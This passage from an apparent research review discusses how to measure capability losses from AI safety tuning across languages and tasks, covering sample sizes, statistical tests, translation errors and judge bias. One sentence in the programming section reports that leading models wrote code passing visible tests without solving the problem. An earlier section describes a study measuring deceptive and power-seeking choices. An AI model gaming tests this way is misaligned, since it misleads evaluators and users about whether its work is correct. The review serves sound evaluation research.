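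The choice of reasoning examples could also hide a loss of capability. The method favours examples that conflict least with safety, to avoid weakening the safety signal. The model therefore gets the least training in the skills that conflict most with safety, which are also the most likely to get worse.

### Moving the work into pretraining

Safety training might reduce a model's abilities less if it took place before those abilities had settled. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one model, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. The researchers then asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in scenarios about deception, power-seeking and similar risks.

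The added documents reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions whose scenarios the documents did not cover. Most of the benefit remained after ordinary tuning. When both models had received the same SFT and DPO and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only during the last tenth of pretraining had most of the effect, so a developer need not restart pretraining from scratch.

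The cost was at most 4 percentage points, averaged over seven capability tests. That is more than NSPO lost on any of the mathematics, coding and knowledge tests above, though the paper calls it minimal. A shortage of ordinary text can't explain the loss, because the researchers added the documents without removing any ordinary text. Safety levels aren't comparable across these studies either, because choosing not to deceive someone in a two-option question is a different skill from refusing a harmful request.

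### Other languages and borderline requests

These experiments provide very little evidence about languages other than English. In Lin's translation test, the model wrote only in English. Niu's team also used OlympiadBench, which contains competition problems in English and Chinese, but their paper gives one overall score.

This gap matters because projection protects only what its reference data cover. When Sun's team used only helpful answers as a reference, Qwen scored 1.9% on SimpleQA after DPO, barely above the 1.6% without projection. With only truthful answers as a reference, it scored 3.2%, close to its original 3.3%. A reference set in English may likewise leave Swahili unprotected. NSPO could even harm Swahili more than tuning without projection, since it pushes changes into directions that its reference examples hardly use, and Swahili text may depend on some of those directions.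 This would be easy to test by adding Swahili examples to the reference set and checking whether Swahili scores improve at the same level of safety.

An inherent loss of capability seems least likely in ordinary mathematics. A word problem about frogs looks nothing like a request for a weapon, so a model should be able to learn to refuse such requests without getting worse at math. Xie's team also avoided much of the loss by having the model rewrite its safety data in its own words.

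The harder cases are requests that could come from either an attacker or a defender. In the study by Campbell's team, students defending live systems often needed to discuss exploits. If an attacker sends exactly the same words and the model has no other way to tell who is asking, no change to the weights can make it refuse the attacker without also refusing the student.

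## How would one measure a difference between tasks or languages?

To find out whether safety tuning harmed a model more in Swahili than in English, researchers need to test it in both languages before and after the tuning and compare the drops in score. Testing only the finished model isn't enough, because it may have been worse at Swahili before the tuning. The same applies to mathematics and programming. Comparing drops takes more questions than many benchmarks contain, and flaws in the tests can easily create a false difference or hide a real one.

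### Setting up the experiment

The team should save a checkpoint after every stage of training. Ryan and colleagues could not separate the effects of SFT and preference tuning in Llama 2 Chat because Meta had not released its SFT checkpoint. If the team mixes safety examples into a larger training run, no checkpoint isolates their effect, so it has to train a second model without them for comparison.

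The experiment also needs a control, because any further training can change a model's scores. The team trains another copy of the same starting checkpoint for the same number of steps on neutral data, such as ordinary answers to harmless requests. The control data should have the same mix of languages as the safety data. Otherwise, a loss in Swahili might come from training only in English rather than from the safety content. Pollanen's two-stage experiment had no such control for its longer training.

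Next, the team has to match safety levels. The original 8B Llama model in the RefusEU study by Krasnodębska and colleagues gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the test requests in English and 34.6% in Latvian. Comparing its capability losses in the two languages after safety tuning would therefore compare the effects of a large safety gain in Latvian with those of a smaller one in English. If the team saves checkpoints throughout safety tuning, it can compare the losses at the points where the model refuses, say, 95% of harmful requests in each language. The losses in the final model also matter because people will use that version.

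The team should then test each checkpoint with a prompt that suits it. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, tried three ways of wording MMLU questions and found that a model's score varied by 2 to 10 points, although they used only 50 questions. The team could try the same set of prompts on every checkpoint, with and without solved examples, and use practice questions to pick the best prompt for each, because picking it on the test itself would favor prompts that scored well by chance. A separate score with a plain prompt would show the performance ordinary users get.

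Finally, the team should sort the failures into wrong answers, refusals, unusable formats and answers in the wrong language. A correct English solution to a Swahili problem counts as a success when measuring whether the model can still do the mathematics, but as a failure when measuring whether it can help a Swahili speaker. The team also has to keep the result for every question. Zhuang and colleagues kept only totals, so they could not test whether the same questions had changed from right to wrong.

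### Subtracting one loss from another

Let $S_0$ be a checkpoint's score before tuning and $S_1$ its score afterwards. The difference in differences is the loss in one language minus the loss in English:

$$
D=\big[S_0(\text{Swahili})-S_1(\text{Swahili})\big]-\big[S_0(\text{English})-S_1(\text{English})\big].
$$

A positive $D$ means that Swahili lost more. For two tasks, mathematics and reading can take the place of the two languages. Here is an invented example in percentage points, including the control:

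| | English | Swahili | Swahili minus English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before tuning | 80 | 50 | |
| Score after neutral training | 79 | 47 | |
| Score after safety tuning | 78 | 45 | |
| Loss from safety tuning | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Loss from neutral training | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Extra loss from safety tuning | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The alignment tax is 3 points higher in Swahili. But 2 of those points also appear after neutral training, so changing the safety examples might do little to remove those 2.

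The team has to test $D$ itself, because one loss can be statistically significant and another not, even when the two don't differ significantly. Suppose that Swahili loses 3 points, give or take 2.5, and English loses 2 points, give or take 2.5. Only the Swahili loss is significant, but the difference between the two losses is just 1 point, with a margin of error of about 3.5 if the measurements are independent.

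### How many questions?

When the same questions go to both checkpoints, only those whose results change can show a loss. Suppose that 10% of the results change: 6% go from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. The loss is 2 points. With $p$ as the share of results that change and $\delta$ as the loss, the number of questions needed is approximately

$$
n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p}{\delta^2}.
$$

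The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real loss. With $p=0.10$ and $\delta=0.02$, the team needs about 1,960 questions. About 118 would go from right to wrong and 78 from wrong to right.

To compare two independent losses, the team has to allow for the uncertainty in both. Detecting a 2-point difference between them takes twice as many questions, or about 3,920 in each language. Most of the tests in this field are much smaller. The following limits come from the same formula, with 10% of results changing and one answer per question:

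| Test | Questions | Smallest detectable loss | Smallest detectable difference between two losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 6.9 points | 9.8 points |
| MGSM, per language | 250 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Belebele, per language | 900 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

The last column applies when the second test is the same size as the first. The experiment can still detect smaller effects, but it would miss them more than a fifth of the time.

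*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives the 10% figure as a typical share of results that change when developers compress a model to make it cheaper to run. Just rerunning the same model or moving it to other hardware or software changed between 1.3% and 2.8% of results. Preference tuning is a different kind of change and could alter far more. If it changed 30% of results, detecting a 2-point loss would take about 5,900 questions, so a small pilot study is the safest way to choose the sample size.

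Even so, comparing results question by question takes far fewer questions than comparing two overall scores as if they came from separate tests. For a model that gets half the questions right, it would take 1,960 questions instead of about 9,800. Kübler and colleagues detected a loss of just 0.3 points in a compressed 70B model with about 20,000 questions. Their method flagged none of the four 8B versions that differed only by a rerun or a change in hardware or software.

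Asking each question several times also makes smaller differences detectable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes noise due to variation in a model's answers to the same question from noise due to the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated answers reduces only the first kind. Wang estimates that two models' HumanEval scores must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if researchers don't pair the results by question. Pairing them lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

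In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove randomness. At temperature zero, a model that would otherwise answer one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time may always get the first right and the second wrong. Small changes in its probabilities could then produce large changes in its results.

Translations of the same question are not independent, because a question that is hard in English is probably hard in other languages too. Miller calculated the standard error of an Anthropic model's average score on MGSM, whose 2,500 questions are translations of 250 problems. It was 0.86 points when he treated all the questions as independent and 1.62 when he grouped the translations of each problem. Belebele has a similar issue within each language, because many of its 900 questions share a passage with another question.

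For $D$, the shared questions can help. The team can calculate a difference in differences for each problem and average the results. If a problem that goes wrong in English also tends to go wrong in Swahili, some of the noise cancels. With a correlation of 0.3 between the changes in the two languages, the number of questions needed per language would fall from 3,920 to about 2,750.

Testing many languages again raises the risk of false alarms. If tuning caused no real loss in any of 23 languages, the number in Dang's study, there would still be a 69% chance of finding a significant difference in at least one, assuming the tests are independent. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, corrects for this by counting every comparison the researchers made, including any they left out of the paper. Under a strict correction for 23 languages, detecting a 2-point loss requires about 3,800 questions per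 language instead of 1,960.

Adding more test questions does not make up for training only one model. Two training runs on the same data can produce different capability losses if the order of the examples or the random starting values differ. Researchers therefore need several runs of both the safety tuning and the control.

It also helps to test the method itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a procedure that includes comparing two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. The original procedure also included changes with a known effect, which it should detect. A multilingual study could include such a change by weakening Swahili in one copy of the model and checking that $D$ rises.

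### Equal in points but not in effect

Suppose that a model's accuracy on four-choice questions falls from 90% to 85% in English and from 40% to 35% in Swahili. The losses are equal in points, but two other common scales disagree about which language lost more:

| Measure | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 5 | 5 |
| Loss in log-odds | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Share of score above chance lost | 8% | 33% |

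The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$ for a score $s$. The odds fall from 9 to 5.7 in English but only from 0.67 to 0.54 in Swahili.

Random guessing gives 25% on a four-choice test. The English score fell from 65 points above that level to 60, while the Swahili score fell from 15 points above it to 10, so the model lost a third of its demonstrated ability in Swahili.

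Percentage points show how many more wrong answers users will get, which is five per hundred in both languages. The share of the above-chance score that is lost is a sensible measure if tuning erases facts, since losing a third of the known answers is serious however few there were. Log-odds make more sense if tuning weakens every answer slightly, because a small weakening changes few answers when the model gets most questions right by a wide margin. But ordinary log-odds don't correct for guessing, which matters a lot for scores as low as these Swahili ones.

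*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) reports that a translation error lowered the chance of a right answer by about 6 to 8 percentage points, or multiplied the odds by roughly 0.65 to 0.72. Multiplying the odds by 0.7 would lower a model's accuracy by 3.7 percentage points if it started at 90%, but by 8.8 if it started at 50%.

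A team should choose its main scale before seeing the results, so that it can't pick the one that shows the most striking difference. If Swahili loses more on all three scales, the conclusion that it loses more is much safer. Another option is to use easier questions in Swahili, so that both languages start at about the same score. The team should choose those questions using a separate run of the baseline, because questions picked because the baseline happened to answer them correctly will tend to show a drop on the next attempt, even without any tuning.

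### Showing that a loss is small

A model may have lost ability even if the measured change isn't statistically significant. With 50 questions, even a large loss could go unnoticed. An equivalence test can provide evidence that the change is smaller than a margin chosen in advance, by rejecting the assumption that it is at least that large. With a margin of 5 points and the usual 5% error rate, this requires the 90% confidence interval for the change to lie entirely between −5 and +5.

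Showing that a loss is smaller than 2 percentage points takes about 2,140 questions if tuning changes the result on 10% of them and the true loss is zero. Showing that the losses in two languages differ by less than 2 points takes twice as many questions in each language, if the two losses are independent.

Yuan used equivalence tests with a margin of ±5 points in the financial-filings study. Starting from one SFT checkpoint, Yuan ran the preference tuning eight times with different random seeds. The three tasks, with 160 questions each, were extracting details from a passage, writing a tool call in JSON (a structured data format) and routing a query to one of five labels. Yuan counted a task as preserved only if it passed the test twice, once allowing for variation between runs and once for variation between questions, and at least seven of the eight runs stayed within 5 points.

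| Task | Before | After | Change | 90% interval, runs | 90% interval, questions | Runs within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | 8 of 8 |
| JSON | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | 7 of 8 |
| Routing | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | 0 of 8 |

Extraction passed and routing clearly failed, but the JSON result was less clear. Both of its intervals exclude zero, so there was a real loss, but one extends just past the margin of −5, so the loss might be larger than the margin. The eight runs produced 45 new JSON errors, 28 of them from just five questions, so treating the runs as 1,280 separate questions would have made the result look more certain than it was.

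The routing loss ranged from 17 to 45 points across the eight runs, so a study with one run could have reported almost any figure in that range. Sorting the errors by type helped explain the loss. Invalid labels, some of them invented in the correct style (such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2"), peaked at 19.6% of answers partway through training and fell to 10.6% by the end, while wrong choices among the five valid labels rose to 25.8%. Most of the final errors were therefore wrong decisions, which a more lenient format check would not fix.

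For extraction, however, exact matching had made performance falsely appear to collapse, because the model wrote section numbers differently. Yuan noticed this in a pilot run and set a more lenient scoring rule before the main study. Setting the rule beforehand matters because one written after seeing the final results could also excuse real errors.

Routing lost more than JSON whether the loss is measured in points or log-odds. Its loss was almost nine times as large in points but only about 1.6 times as large in log-odds (2.15 compared with 1.38), because JSON's error rate nearly quadrupled from a very low start. The 5-point margin is also quite generous for JSON, since a loss of that size would multiply its errors by five.

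Yuan didn't train a control on neutral data, so we can't separate the effect of the preferences from that of the extra training. The extraction result may also look better than it should, because at least 81 of its 160 questions concerned the same company and section of a filing as one of the preference pairs. Routing had no such overlap. Two of the eight runs repeated pilot runs whose results Yuan had seen before fixing the plan, but leaving them out doesn't change any of the three verdicts. With only three tasks and one small model, we can't tell which feature of routing made it so vulnerable.

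### The same question in another language

Parallel tests ask the same questions in every language, so differences in topic or difficulty should not distort the comparison. Belebele does this for reading in 122 language varieties, and Global MMLU for school and professional subjects in 42 languages. Translation quality varies, though. In *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), professionals corrected the translations for 14 languages, volunteers and other contributors worked on 11, and 16 had only machine translation.

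A small translation mistake can change what a question tests. In one example from Thellmann and colleagues, the French translation turned a question about whether something was morally wrong into one about whether it was factually false. In a Slovenian mathematics problem, feet became metres but the numbers stayed the same. GPT-5.2 flagged at least one error in about 63% of the translated questions in their analysis. The errors lowered accuracy by about 4 points overall, but the ranking of the eight models they tested hardly changed.

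That is somewhat reassuring for a before-and-after comparison, because the same mistakes affect both scores. But unanswerable questions can hide part of a loss. If a fifth of the Swahili questions are impossible to answer, a model that loses 5 points on the rest will appear to lose only 4, so the worst-translated language may seem to have the lowest tax. Translation errors also won't cancel completely if tuning changes how well a model guesses what an awkward sentence means.

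Translation errors can be severe. In an audit of Icelandic tests, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) found that fewer than 10% of a small sample of machine-translated MMLU questions were valid. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (2026) reports that when people corrected machine-translated tasks for AI agents, scores rose by 10.9 to 32.7 points. Errors also tend to be more common in low-resource languages, where researchers most need good tests. In *BabelArena* (2026), another test for agents, raters gave the translations an average of 4.28 out of 5 in high-resource languages and 3.91 in low-resource ones.

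Correcting a test's translations changes some languages' scores more than others'. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a cleaned version of MILU, a test in Indian languages. After the cleaning, accuracy in each language shifted in proportion to the number of flaws its questions had contained. A team comparing capability losses across languages should therefore have bilingual reviewers check every question first, then use only those that are free of flaws in all the languages.

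Even a perfectly translated question can test cultural knowledge as well as language ability. Singh and colleagues had people review 2,850 MMLU questions and found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 85% were about North America or Europe. A drop in a model's score on American law questions in Swahili may mean that it has lost facts it learned in English, not that its Swahili has got worse. Their dataset marks these questions so that researchers can report them separately. Science and mathematics questions seldom need such knowledge, so they are better for isolating the effect of language.

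### Memorised answers and biased judges

Many of these questions have been on the internet for years, and models may have trained on them. This contamination can affect one language more than another. If a model memorised the answers to an English test but not its Swahili translation, tuning that disrupts the memorised text could lower only the English score. Tuning can also raise only the English score if its data contain some of the English test questions. New questions are the best protection. Yuan also checked that none of the 480 test prompts appeared word for word in the training data, although such a check can miss paraphrases and translations.

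Old tests can also become too easy. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* cites a study of 60 popular benchmarks in which 29 were so saturated that they could hardly separate the best models. An English score near 100% has little room to rise after tuning, while a lower Swahili score has plenty. The survey also cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

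Essays and conversations often need a judge model, which may be less reliable in some languages. Let $a$ be the share of good answers that the judge accepts and $b$ the share of bad answers that it wrongly accepts. The loss that researchers observe is then

$$
\text{observed loss}=(a-b)\times\text{true loss}.
$$

If the judge accepts 95% of good English answers and 5% of bad ones, a 10-point drop in the share of good answers appears as 9 points. If it accepts 80% and 20% in Latvian, the same drop appears as 6. The judge creates this 3-point difference between the languages even though it is equally strict before and after tuning in each one. The error could go in either direction if the judge also gives higher scores to the style that preference tuning produces, and recognises that style more easily in English.

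Using several judges can help reveal the problem. When Krasnodębska and colleagues compared safety classifiers, two disagreed noticeably, so the researchers used a third model to decide the answers on which those two differed. But all three models can make the same mistakes, so bilingual people should grade a sample of answers from every language and checkpoint, without knowing which model wrote them. Their grades can then be used to estimate $a$ and $b$ for each language and correct the observed losses.

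### Letting the computer check the code

Programming tasks avoid much of this trouble. A researcher can translate a problem's description into Swahili and run the same tests on the resulting program, so scoring requires no knowledge of Swahili or judgment of style. This makes programming one of the cleanest ways to compare losses between human languages, provided that bilingual programmers check the translations.

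The tests may still accept a faulty program if they don't try inputs such as an empty list or a negative number. Accepting faulty programs makes any loss look smaller, by the same formula as for judge models. HumanEval+ reduces this problem by running many more tests on each program. A model that can see the tests might also write code that passes them without solving the problem. *EvalSafetyGap* describes a report by the evaluator METR in which leading models did this, so at least some tests should stay hidden.

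Comparing programming with mathematics is harder because there are no parallel questions. A 5-point loss on HumanEval and a 5-point loss on MATH500 might reflect very different amounts of damage, as with the English and Swahili scores above. The team could include easy and hard problems in each subject and compare sets that have similar baseline scores. It should also test each skill in more than one format. Otherwise a model that has trouble formatting code blocks could appear to have lost programming ability.

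Measuring coding agents also requires running long tasks repeatedly. In Wang's comparison of training runs on SWE-bench Verified, the noise from variation between agents' attempts was about six times the noise from the choice of problems. Averaging 36 attempts per problem would let researchers detect differences about a quarter as large as they could with one attempt. With 500 problems, this would require 18,000 attempts for each checkpoint, before adding a control or a second language.
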